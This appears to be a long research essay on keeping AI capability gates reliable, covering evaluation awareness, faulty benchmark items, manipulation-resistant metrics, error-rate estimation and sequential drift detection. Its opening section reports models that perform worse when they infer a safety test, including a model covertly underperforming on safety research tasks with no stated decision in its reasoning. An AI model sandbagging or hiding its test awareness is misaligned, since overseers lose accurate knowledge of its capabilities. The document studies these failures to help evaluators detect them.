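Hsu and Arnesen measured safe behaviour, not skill. But a capability gate also depends on whether the model does what it is asked, and the purpose the model infers for a prompt affects that too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, complied with safety test prompts 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of capability than when it treated it as a test of safety. A model that treats a question about viruses as a test of whether it will refuse may therefore score low even if it could answer correctly.

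Something similar may also happen with tasks that contain nothing obviously dangerous. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi cites an OpenAI test that presented matched programming tasks as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria with the safety framing and about 16% with the capabilities framing. Instructions to be careful increased the gap by half. OpenAI had no evidence that the difference was strategic. One of its researchers suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly.

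Whatever the reason, the lower score understated what the model could do. Reading the model's reasoning would often have missed this, since in most of the original work sessions it contained no obvious decision to underperform. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitors that read a model's output will likewise miss awareness of being tested if the model does not put it into words. It found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed. It also found that plausible tasks mattered more than realistic surroundings, and that removing instructions for a model to reflect on its own thinking could eliminate awareness even in capable models.

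Evaluators could adapt OpenAI's framing test for a gate by presenting the same items as ordinary work, as a capability test and as a safety test. If the score hardly changes, the apparent purpose of the items probably isn't important. A 20-point change would mean that the gate's result depends heavily on something the testers did not mean to measure. The test would not detect a model that underperforms under every framing.

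OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness can lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. It also reports that the test still ranked models usefully. A useful ranking is less reassuring for a gate, which compares each score with a fixed threshold. If every score is 20 points too low, the ranking doesn't change, but a gate with a threshold of 50 will clear a model that scored 45 and should have scored 65.

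OpenAI also notes that a test environment may seem realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next. This counts as decay only if new models recognise the test more often than equally capable older models, perhaps because their training data contain more writing about AI tests. The rise in test recognition among Chinese models is not enough to show decay, because those models were also becoming more capable. Evaluators would need to compare an old large model with an equally capable new small one, as they would for gains from better elicitation.

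*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies for models' awareness that they are being tested: making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of training data, and suppressing the awareness inside the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, confirm that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Evaluators who start using one of these remedies should also run the old version of the test for a while, so that they can tell the remedy's effect from a change in the model.

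### Defective questions

A test can also become less useful because some of its questions were always faulty. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of these problems that its models often failed to solve. For at least 82 of them (59.4%), the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because the auditors chose problems that models had failed, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of it.

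Faulty questions lower scores by more points as models improve. If 16% of questions reject every correct answer but are otherwise typical, a model that can solve 30% of the questions will score about 25%, which is 5 points too low. A model that can solve 90% will score about 76%, which is 14 points too low. The test understates ability by more with each generation even though its faults haven't changed, and in a difference-in-differences calculation this would look like decay.

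The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This raises scores while the faulty checks lower them, so the resulting scores could be too high or too low. It can also make successes misleading, because a model that passes a faulty check that rejects most correct solutions may have remembered the expected answer.

To tell whether faulty items or decay caused the growing gap, evaluators can remove the faulty items and rescore both old and new models. If the gap disappears, the faulty items caused it. Evaluators should choose which items to remove by examining the questions, without looking at which models failed them. Otherwise, they may remove hard but valid items and make the gate overrate strong models.

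### A metric that resists manipulation

One could try to design a score that manipulation cannot improve, instead of looking for manipulation afterwards. Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* that this is possible under fairly strict conditions. They study the automatic recommendation of videos and posts, where a regulator limits how much harmful content a platform may show. An automatic detector gives each item a harm score between 0 and 1.

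A platform can show the same harmful content with different captions or wording. If the detector gives one version 0.85 and another 0.10, the platform can choose the second and greatly improve its average without reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson therefore sort equivalent versions into classes and give every version the highest score in its class. They prove that, among scores that treat all versions in a class alike and never go below the detector's own score, this is the lowest possible. It follows that

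*H* ≤ *M* / *α* + *η*

where *H* is the share of recommendations that are harmful, *M* is the platform's average score, *α* is the lowest class score among harmful classes, and *η* is an upper limit on errors in labelling and classification.

In the example, the regulator accepts an average score of up to 0.20. With *α* = 0.85 and no labelling errors, at most 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24%, of recommendations can be harmful. An error limit of 0.05 would raise this limit to 29%. If the regulator used the detector's original scores, the lowest-scoring harmful version would score 0.10, and the same calculation would give a limit of 200%, which rules out nothing.

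The proof holds for anything the platform chooses to show, but only within a fixed, published procedure. It assumes that the platform cannot invent new versions, change the rules or tamper with the labels, and that the regulator measures exposure without sampling error. The limit *η* must also hold for each version separately, not just on average, because a platform could show mostly the versions with wrong labels.

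A capability gate could use the same idea by asking each question in several equivalent ways and counting the best answer. A developer then couldn't lower the score by training the model to refuse one wording. But the guarantee holds only if at least one version of every relevant item gets a high score. It fails if the model underperforms on every version or the tester uses weak prompts throughout. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. With five versions and a standard error of 3 points each, chance would add about 3.5 points, so the threshold would need to allow for this.

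### Matching causes to patterns

Evaluators learn most by comparing several sources, because causes that look alike in one source often look different in another. For example, better elicitation after a clearance can contradict the gate as convincingly as decay does, but it doesn't affect a re-test that uses only the methods available when the clearance was given. A new reporting law can multiply incident counts without changing any test result.

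The table shows the pattern each cause would produce on its own. A real gate may be affected by several causes at once, and leaked answers could raise the score enough to hide the drop from trained refusals. A mixed pattern is a reason to investigate each cause separately.

| Cause | Gate compared with audit test | New secret items | Re-tests and outside teams | Uplift trials and real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
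| More of the tested models are capable | No shift | Same score as old items | More wrong clearances, but the same share of capable models missed | More models with high uplift |
| Leaked answers or practice on similar tasks | Gate rises faster | Lower score | Fewer abilities found than the gate score implies | Less uplift than the score predicts |
| Training to refuse test-like questions | Gate falls behind | Higher score, unless the refusals cover the whole subject | Fine-tuning quickly recovers the ability | More uplift than predicted with safeguards off |
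| Less effort in the gate's elicitation | Gate falls behind if the audit keeps up its effort | Same score with the same weak methods | Large gains even with methods known at the clearance date | More uplift than predicted |
| Evaluation awareness | No shift if models recognise both tests | Same score if the new items look equally artificial | Scores change with the stated purpose | Behaviour differs from that in all the tests |
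| Defective items | Gate falls behind as models improve | Higher score if the new items are sound | Removing the faulty items closes the gap | More uplift than the uncorrected score predicts |
| An error present since adoption | Constant difference | Same score if the new items share the error | Equally capable old and new models missed equally often | Same discrepancy for old and new models |
| Better elicitation after clearance | No shift if both tests use the same methods | Same score with the same methods | Higher scores only with the later methods | New abilities appear once users have the new tools |
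| More complete incident reporting | No shift | Same score | No change | More reports, but no change in uplift trials |

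## Estimating error rates without certain ground truth

To show that a gate misses capable models more often than it used to, evaluators must know which models were capable, and no source can establish that with certainty. Uplift trials, outside teams, re-tests and incident records can all miss a capability, and an uplift trial can also show an apparent uplift that is due to chance.

If evaluators treat one of these sources as the truth anyway, they measure how often the gate agrees with that source. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) calls this "apparent" accuracy. Suppose 30 of 100 models have the capability. The gate flags 24 of those 30 and clears 63 of the other 70. A red team finds the capability in 21 of the 30 and reports no false positives.

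| | Gate's sensitivity | Gate's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 80% | 90% |
| Apparent, if the red team's misses are unrelated to the gate's | 80% | 82% |
| Apparent, if the red team also misses every model the gate missed | 100% | 87% |

If the red team's misses are unrelated to the gate's, some of the gate's correct flags look wrong because the red team failed to confirm them. If both miss the same models, the gate appears to catch every capable model even though it cleared six of them. Testing more models would not remove either error.

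Obradović found a large error of this kind in a rapid COVID-19 test. The test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with laboratory PCR tests. But PCR also misses infections, often because the swab contains no virus, and a rapid test on a similar swab will probably miss them too. If PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%.

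False positives in the reference matter most when capable models are rare. Suppose a gate clears 40 models, 2 of which are capable. If trials of all 40 detect both but wrongly show uplift for 5% of the other 38, or about 2 models, then about half of the gate's apparent misses will be false.

### Correcting for partial checking

Evaluators also don't have the resources to check every model, and they tend to check flagged and cleared models at different rates. In this invented example, every check is correct.

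| | Models | Checked | Proved capable | Estimated capable in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 × 5/6 = 8.3 |
| Cleared | 40 | 8 | 2 | 40 × 2/8 = 10 |

Among the checked models, the gate flagged 5 of 7 capable ones, so its naive sensitivity is 71%. But evaluators checked 60% of the flags and only 20% of the clearances, so most of the missed capabilities are still undiscovered. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 scales each group up to its full size:

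sensitivity = 8.3 / (8.3 + 10) ≈ 45%

The same method raises specificity from 86% to 95%. The correction can be larger in practice. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a heart test given to 487 emergency patients, of whom only 78 had the definitive examination. The test's sensitivity was 74% among those 78 patients and 24% after correction.

The corrected figure depends heavily on a few missed capabilities. If the eight checked clearances had included one capable model instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would be 63%. It would be 100% with none and 36% with three. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which a cervical cancer test had a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case among the 435 participants would have reduced it to 70%.

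Finding 2 capable models among 8 randomly chosen clearances means that all 40 clearances could include anywhere from 2 to 24 (95% interval). The gate's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 26% to 81%, even without allowing for uncertainty about the flags. If evaluators checked 20 clearances and found 5 capable models, the sensitivity estimate would still be 45%, but the range would narrow to between 33% and 58%.

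### Choosing which models to check

The correction assumes that, within both the cleared and the flagged group, the choice of which models to check does not depend on their true capability. Evaluators can therefore check flagged models at a higher rate than cleared ones, but they cannot select cleared models for checking because they look suspicious.

Outside testers often choose models because they look dangerous. Wrong clearances are also easier to confirm than correct ones. Both effects make capable models too common among the checked clearances. The opposite happens if a developer gives outsiders access only to its weaker models.

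Even a moderate link between a cleared model's capability and its chance of being checked changes the estimates considerably, and the strength of that link can't be determined from the counts. If capable cleared models were three times as likely to be checked as other cleared models, the counts in the example would imply 4 missed capabilities instead of 10, and a sensitivity of 68%. If they were a third as likely, the counts would imply 20 missed capabilities and a sensitivity of 29%.

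Evaluators can make the assumption true by randomly selecting which clearances to check. They should draw from a complete list of cleared models and report any model they could not access instead of replacing it, because substituting one that is easier to access would bring the bias back. They should also check a random sample of flags.

Cleared models don't all need the same chance of being checked, as long as evaluators fix the chances in advance and none is zero. Suppose 10 of the 40 clearances were close calls, and evaluators check 5 of these and 3 of the other 30. Each checked close call then represents 2 models, and each of the other checked models represents 10. If two of the checked close calls prove capable and none of the other three do, the estimate is 4 missed capabilities. However, finding none in those three checks is still compatible with as many as 18 capable models among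 the 30.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested random human checks on a related problem. Evaluators often use one language model to judge whether other models' agents completed their tasks, then correct the verdicts with error rates measured once. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, this correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions. When people checked a random sample of the verdicts, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human checks as the default wherever the budget allows.

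### Two imperfect tests and no reference

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that the results of two imperfect tests can sometimes be used to estimate the error rates of both. Their method, a latent class model, treats each case's true class as an unobserved, or latent, variable. It requires two groups that differ in how common the condition is.

Applying a gate and an audit test to two groups of models leaves six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the share of capable models in each group. Every model falls into one of four categories, depending on which tests flag it. The proportions in these categories add up to one within each group, so each group supplies three independent proportions, and the two groups supply six.

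Let *π* be the share of capable models in a group, *S*₁ and *S*₂ the sensitivities of the gate and the audit test, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ their specificities. The probabilities of the four results are

- both flag: *πS*₁*S*₂ + (1 − *π*)(1 − *C*₁)(1 − *C*₂)
- only the gate flags: *πS*₁(1 − *S*₂) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *C*₁)*C*₂
- only the audit test flags: *π*(1 − *S*₁)*S*₂ + (1 − *π*)*C*₁(1 − *C*₂)
- neither flags: *π*(1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂) + (1 − *π*)*C*₁*C*₂

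The likelihood is the product, over both groups, of these probabilities, each raised to the power of the number of models with that result. The estimates are the six values that maximize the likelihood.

There are always two equally good solutions, because swapping the labels "capable" and "not capable" gives the same probabilities. To choose between them, evaluators must assume that a test flags capable models more often than others, which is a weak requirement. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies a latent class model to repeated verdicts from AI judges, a small model met it despite accepting 78.6% of the wrong answers.

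Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well in this case.

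#### When the tests share errors

The formulas multiply the two tests' error rates, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the model's true capability. For example, the audit test must be no more likely to miss a capable model when the gate has also missed it. Hui and Walter consider this assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less likely to hold for a gate and an audit test that use the same benchmark questions, prompts or agent software.

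Suppose one group of 100 models contains 50 capable ones and another group of 100 contains 25. Both tests have a sensitivity of 60% and no false positives, but they tend to miss the same capable models.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag | 24 | 12 |
| Only the gate flags | 6 | 3 |
| Only the audit test flags | 6 | 3 |
| Neither flags | 64 | 82 |
| Truly capable | 50 | 25 |
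| Capable according to the latent class model | 37.5 | 18.75 |

The model estimates both sensitivities at 80%. It fits all eight counts exactly, so the evaluator cannot tell from the data that both estimates are 20 points too high. Capture-recapture estimates are wrong for the same reason.

Extra tests make some checks of fit possible, but those checks are unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which shared errors. A standard diagnostic plot correctly indicated dependence between those two 12% of the time and wrongly indicated it between the other two 65% of the time. The analysis typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by about 9 percentage points.

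AI graders are a likely source of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

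The method also assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups. This is doubtful if the capable models in one group are far above the threshold and those in the other are just above it. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which one AI judge's sensitivity was 84% for the shortest third of agents' runs and 18% for the longest.

### Letting sensitivity change after adoption

Models tested before and after a gate's adoption are unsuitable as the two groups in a standard latent class model, which assumes that the gate is equally accurate in both, because decay makes its accuracy differ. Letting the gate's sensitivity differ between the groups adds a seventh unknown, and letting its specificity differ adds an eighth, but there are still only six proportions from which to estimate them. Collecting more models of the same kind does not help, because many combinations of values will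 still fit equally well.

One solution is to split each period into two groups with different shares of capable models, such as models from large and small developers. The four groups give 12 proportions for estimating 10 unknowns: two sensitivities and two specificities for the gate, one sensitivity and one specificity for the audit test, and the share of capable models in each group. This still requires independent errors and an audit test whose accuracy has not changed.

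The other solution is to add outside information through a Bayesian model. Evaluators state a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown before seeing the data, and then update it with the data. The arithmetic is simple if the checks are accurate and evaluators choose models at random, regardless of the gate's verdict. Suppose they find that the gate flagged 5 of the 6 capable models from before adoption and 4 of the 8 from afterwards.

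A uniform prior treats every sensitivity from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *x* flags among *n* capable models, the updated distribution is Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1). This gives Beta(6, 2) before adoption, with a mean of 75%, and Beta(5, 5) afterwards, with a mean of 50%. The probability that sensitivity fell is 88%, but the size of the change is very uncertain, with plausible values from a fall of about 65 points to a rise of about 15.

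| Prior | Probability that sensitivity fell |
|---|---|
| Uniform in each period | 88% |
| Centred on 80% in each period, with the weight of ten models (Beta(8, 2)) | 85% |
| Change in log-odds centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | about 68% |

Under the third prior, a gate's sensitivity probably changes little. If it were 80% before adoption, there would be a 95% chance that it was between 60% and 91% afterwards. Someone who thinks gates rarely decay could reasonably choose this prior, and would regard the same 14 models as only weak evidence of decay. Evaluators should therefore state their priors before they see the data and show the result under several of them.

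Adding an imperfect audit test also requires priors for its sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, an analysis of tests for a parasitic disease in African livestock, used informative priors after finding that its two groups had similar disease rates. This is legitimate, but when the data cannot separate the unknowns, the estimates partly reflect the priors.

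Evaluators can detect a collapse in sensitivity with a handful of capable models per period, but not a modest decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% with a one-sided 5% test, they would need about 62 verified capable models in each period. Detecting a fall from 80% to 40% would take about 16 per period. Few gates will have even 16, and the models in the two periods would also have to be about equally capable.

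### Bounds when the assumptions are not credible

Evaluators who can't justify assuming either that checking was random or that errors are independent can report the range of values compatible with the data. In the partial-checking example, 32 clearances and 4 flags remain unchecked. Sensitivity is lowest if all of these unchecked results are wrong, which gives 5 / 39, or 13%. It is highest if they are all correct, which gives 9 / 11, or 82%.

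That range is wide, but if evaluators knew that the gate's sensitivity had been above 82% before adoption, they could still conclude that it fell for this set of models, whatever the unchecked ones are like. Otherwise, the ranges for the two periods overlap, and the bounds alone cannot show that sensitivity fell.

Bounds can also account for errors in the reference. In one of Obradović's examples, two tests agree in 90% of cases, and the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The other test's sensitivity and specificity could each be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If that test is more likely than not to repeat the reference's errors, the range narrows to between 80% and 90%. This narrower range is more credible when a gate and an outside team use similar methods.

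Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study panels of AI models whose errors may depend on one another in any way. They prove that, without outside information about accuracy, the panel's answers are compatible with any share of true cases from 0 to 100%. If *w* is the share of cases that a test flags, and outside evidence guarantees a sensitivity of at least *a* and a specificity of at least *b*, then the true share *π* satisfies

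(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ *π* ≤ *w* / *a*

with limits of 0 and 1. If an audit test flags 30% of models, and its sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 90%, then between 22% and 38% of the models are capable. The guarantees could come from random checks, or from models that developers have deliberately trained to have or lack a harmless stand-in skill. These formulas leave out sampling error, which would widen the bounds considerably with only a few dozen models.

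Published applications of these methods to AI mostly estimate the errors of AI judges, which may grade thousands of answers. We know of no published work that uses any of these methods to estimate a capability gate's sensitivity.

### Capability as a continuous scale

All these methods treat a model as either capable or not, but most capabilities come in degrees. A model just above the threshold may differ less from one just below it than from the strongest model on the market. Item response theory, developed for school and psychological tests, places test-takers and questions on one continuous scale. Applied to a gate, it gives the probability of a flag for a model with capability *θ* as

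*p*(*θ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the capability at which the gate flags half of models, and *a* is how sharply it separates models around that point. Suppose *a* is 2, and *b* and the intended threshold are both 0. The gate then flags 62% of models at *θ* = 0.25 and 95% at *θ* = 1.5, so its average sensitivity depends on how far above the threshold the models are.

Decay would appear as a rise in *b*, a fall in *a*, or both. If *b* rose from 0 to 0.5, the chance of flagging a model at *θ* = 1 would fall from 88% to 73%. Holding *θ* fixed compares equally capable models, provided that *θ* comes from tests that are separate from the gate and that developers have not trained their models for.

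A single scale may also be too simple. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, but notes that no single number can capture what a model can do. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to eight benchmarks of safe behaviour, using up to 192 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' results, while three explained 77%. Dangerous capabilities could have a different structure, but *θ* should probably come from tests close to the capability in question. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, scores hazardous knowledge on such a scale, separately from refusals and the harmfulness of answers.

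Even 192 models are few for this kind of analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the sample in half and fitted their statistical model to each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 questions that separated models best in one half kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness in the other. Adding priors raised this to 68%. Estimates for a gate with 50 verdicts would depend even more on the priors.

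Although the decision to release a model is yes or no, evaluators can use the probability that a model is capable when they estimate the gate's accuracy. If a model scores 0.2 above the threshold on independent tests, with a standard error of 0.5, there is about a 66% chance that it is capable. Evaluators can count it as 0.66 of a capable model when they calculate sensitivity, so that a borderline case has less weight than a certain one.

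## Sequential alarms when there are few models

Whenever a new uplift trial or red-team report arrives, evaluators can re-estimate how often a gate misses capable models. It is tempting to run an ordinary significance test each time and declare that the gate has decayed as soon as *p* falls below 0.05. But such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if evaluators run it once. Each further test on the growing data gives a run of bad luck another chance to look significant. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall chance of a false alarm when researchers repeat a 5% test at regular intervals:

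| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If the testing never stops, a false alarm is certain. Companies that use AI judges often repeat a test on the most recent scores whenever a new one comes in. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that on simulated streams in which nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

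Sequential procedures allow repeated looks at the data. Some fix the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. Others limit the chance that a false alarm ever happens. Both lead to a detection delay, which is the number of observations between a real shift and the alarm.

### The cumulative sum chart

E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial quality control. For a capability gate, each observation is a verified clearance, meaning one that independent evidence has confirmed or contradicted. Suppose 5% of verified clearances are missed capabilities when the gate works properly, and evaluators want to detect a rise to 25%.

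Each result changes the sum by the logarithm of how much more likely it is after the shift than before. A miss is five times as likely (25% against 5%), so it adds log 5, or 1.61. A confirmed clearance is slightly less likely (75% against 95%), so it subtracts 0.24. The rule is

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + score of the new result)

and evaluators raise the alarm when *W* reaches 3. Two misses in a row are enough, as are three misses with up to seven confirmed clearances among them.

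The sum never falls below zero because a long good record would otherwise hide a later decline. Steiner and Woodall's *Debate* (2016) describes this problem in a chart that surgeons use to track patient deaths. That chart has no floor, so a surgeon with a good record can be far from the limit when performance gets worse. In the paper's simulation of six deaths in a row after 93 ordinary patients, the cumulative sum chart was over its limit every time, while the chart without a floor was over its limit only 32% of the time.

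Wald's approximation gives a quick estimate of how the chart will perform. While the gate is sound, the sum changes by an average of −0.144 per verified clearance, ignoring the floor. After the shift it changes by +0.225. With an alarm level of *h*,

- average run length ≈ (*e*ʰ − *h* − 1) / 0.144, or about 110 verified clearances when *h* is 3
- average detection delay ≈ (*h* + *e*⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.225, or about 9.

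The approximation ignores overshoot, the amount by which the sum jumps past the alarm level. *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection* (2012) notes that the approximation is accurate for large alarm levels, but the level here is 3, less than twice what a single miss adds to the sum. An exact calculation, which follows every value the sum can take, gives about 246 verified clearances between false alarms and 12.5 to detect the shift. The chart therefore detects the shift more slowly than the approximation suggests, but it also raises fewer false alarms.

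How long this takes in years depends on how many clearances evaluators verify:

| Verified clearances per year | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 123 years | 6.3 years |
| 4 | 62 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 25 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 12 years | 7.5 months |

The proposed two human trials a year might verify about four clearances if each trial covered two cleared models. At that rate, the chart has only a 16% chance of raising the alarm in the first year after the shift. If evaluators check a random quarter of all clearances, the developer issues 50 clearances for every 12.5 checks, and 12 or 13 of those 50 would be missed capabilities.

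Smaller shifts take far longer to detect. Steiner and Woodall's chart is designed to detect a doubling in the odds of death from a base rate of 5%. After such a shift, each patient adds about 0.017 to the sum on average, a thirteenth of what a verified clearance adds in the gate example. Such a chart is practical for a hospital with hundreds of operations a year, but with only four verified clearances a year, it is only practical to monitor a gate for near-total failure.

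### The same evidence as a bet

An e-process treats the same results as a series of bets against the gate. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each result, at odds that would be fair if 5% of clearances were wrong. A miss multiplies the money by 5, and a confirmed clearance multiplies it by 0.79 (75% divided by 95%). While the gate is sound, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.79 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to profit. A large gain is therefore evidence that the gate is no longer sound.

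Ville's inequality says how strong that evidence is. For a fair or unfavourable game that starts at 1 and never goes negative,

*P*(the money ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

With *α* = 5%, the alarm level is 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however many results come in. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that this kind of evidence remains valid no matter when or why someone decides to stop or continue testing. Evaluators can therefore check the evidence daily or commission another trial because the last one looked worrying.

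The table follows six verified clearances, using unrounded scores. The last column is an e-detector, which needs a separate explanation.

| Result | Cumulative sum (alarm at 3) | E-process (alarm at 20) | E-detector (alarm at 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 1.61 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Confirmed | 1.37 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Miss | 2.98 | 19.7 | 28.7 |
| Confirmed | 2.75 | 15.6 | 23.4 |
| Confirmed | 2.51 | 12.3 | 19.3 |
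| Miss | 4.12 | 61.5 | 101.5 |

The second miss raises both the cumulative sum and the e-process to just below their alarm levels, and the third raises them well above. The two methods agree because the e-process equals the exponential of the cumulative sum as long as the sum has not touched its floor, so an alarm level of 3 for the sum corresponds to about 20 (*e*³) for the e-process.

The betting test and the cumulative sum respond differently to misses after a good run. Twenty confirmed clearances would shrink the bettor's money to less than 0.01, and it would then take five misses in a row to reach the alarm threshold of 20. The cumulative sum would be at zero after the same run, so two misses in a row would be enough to trigger its alarm.

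Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up all the bets. In its simplest form, the total follows

*M*ₙ = multiplier × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1)

If evaluators raise the alarm when *M* reaches 1/*α*, the average run length is at least 1/*α*. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's. An e-process with an alarm level of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but an e-detector with the same level may raise one about every 20 observations, since a single miss after seven confirmed clearances already takes it past 20. The table therefore uses an alarm level of 100. Shin and colleagues also show how to keep Ville's stronger guarantee by giving each new bet a smaller stake, but detection then takes longer the longer the gate was in use before the shift.

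The e-detector's guarantee holds even if results are dependent or come from different distributions, as long as the chance of a miss, given everything seen so far, stays at or below 5% while the gate is sound. Nobody knows a gate's error rate precisely enough to be sure of that. If evaluators had found 2 misses in 40 earlier checks, the true share of misses could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. If it were 10%, the cumulative sum chart would raise an alarm every 58 verified clearances on average instead of every 246, even if the gate had not decayed.

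Evaluators can set the assumed share near the top of the plausible range, which reduces false alarms but slows detection. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proposes a framework for detecting a change when the distributions before and after it are both unknown. Such methods still have to estimate the gate's normal behaviour from the very little data it supplies.

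### Bayesian change-point models

A Bayesian model gives the probability that the gate has already decayed, which is easier to explain to a decision-maker than a run length. It needs one more assumption, the chance *ρ* that decay sets in between one verified clearance and the next. If *q* is the current probability that the gate has decayed, evaluators first raise it to *q*′ = *q* + (1 − *q*)*ρ* and then update it with the new result:

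new *q* = *q*′*L* / (*q*′*L* + 1 − *q*′)

Here *L* is the same multiplier as before, 5 for a miss and 0.79 for a confirmed clearance. For the six results in the table, the final probability depends heavily on *ρ*:

| Assumed chance of decay per verified clearance | Probability of decay after the third miss |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34% |
| 2% | 69% |
| 10% | 95% |

If evaluators raise the alarm when the estimated probability of decay reaches 95%, the chance that the alarm comes before any decay is at most 5%, but only if *ρ* is right. There is no record of decayed gates from which to estimate *ρ*, so choosing it is largely a matter of judgement. A cautious evaluator should publish the results for several values of *ρ*.

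Speed is not a strong reason to prefer either the cumulative sum chart or the Bayesian method. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared the methods on simulated data, with the same average run length for each. The cumulative sum chart had the shortest delay in the worst case, which is a change at the very start of monitoring, but the Bayesian method was faster for many later changes.

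If a trial leaves it uncertain whether a cleared model was capable, the Bayesian model lets evaluators enter how strongly the trial favours capability. A chart that accepts only "miss" or "confirmed" would force them to choose one.

### Getting more from each model

For long run lengths, Halme and Koivunen give the shortest possible delay as roughly

delay ≈ log(average run length) / *I*

where *I*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that one observation adds to the sum after the shift. In the gate example, *I* is 0.225. Because of the logarithm, doubling the time between false alarms costs only about three more verified clearances. The more effective way to shorten the delay is to raise *I* or collect observations faster.

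#### Scores instead of yes or no

Recording only whether each result is a miss discards most of what the trial measured. Evaluators can instead record how many standard deviations each independent result lies above the gate's prediction. Suppose a miss is a result more than 1.645 standard deviations above the prediction, and the errors are roughly normal. Then 5% of results will be misses before any decay, and 25% will be if decay raises every result by 0.97 standard deviations. For this shift, *I* is 0.47 when evaluators record the distances, about twice its value when they record only misses.

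With the same 246 observations between false alarms, the average delay falls from 12.5 observations to about 8. At four verified clearances a year, the alarm comes more than a year sooner. This gain depends on whether developers recorded numerical predictions and whether the results are comparable between models.

#### Archived models as a fixed reference

New models arrive slowly, but evaluators can rerun the current gate on archived models as often as they like. Li tested this idea on AI judges. At regular intervals, he had the current judge score some answers from a set that people had already scored. The answers never changed, so a shift in their scores could come only from the judge. He ran one e-process on these scores and another on the product the judge was monitoring.

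In the main experiments, the judge re-scored one of 200 reference answers for every five items in the stream. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version of the same model family, the reference answers revealed the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. A conventional chart with a calibrated alarm level detected it in only 8% and 40% of runs.

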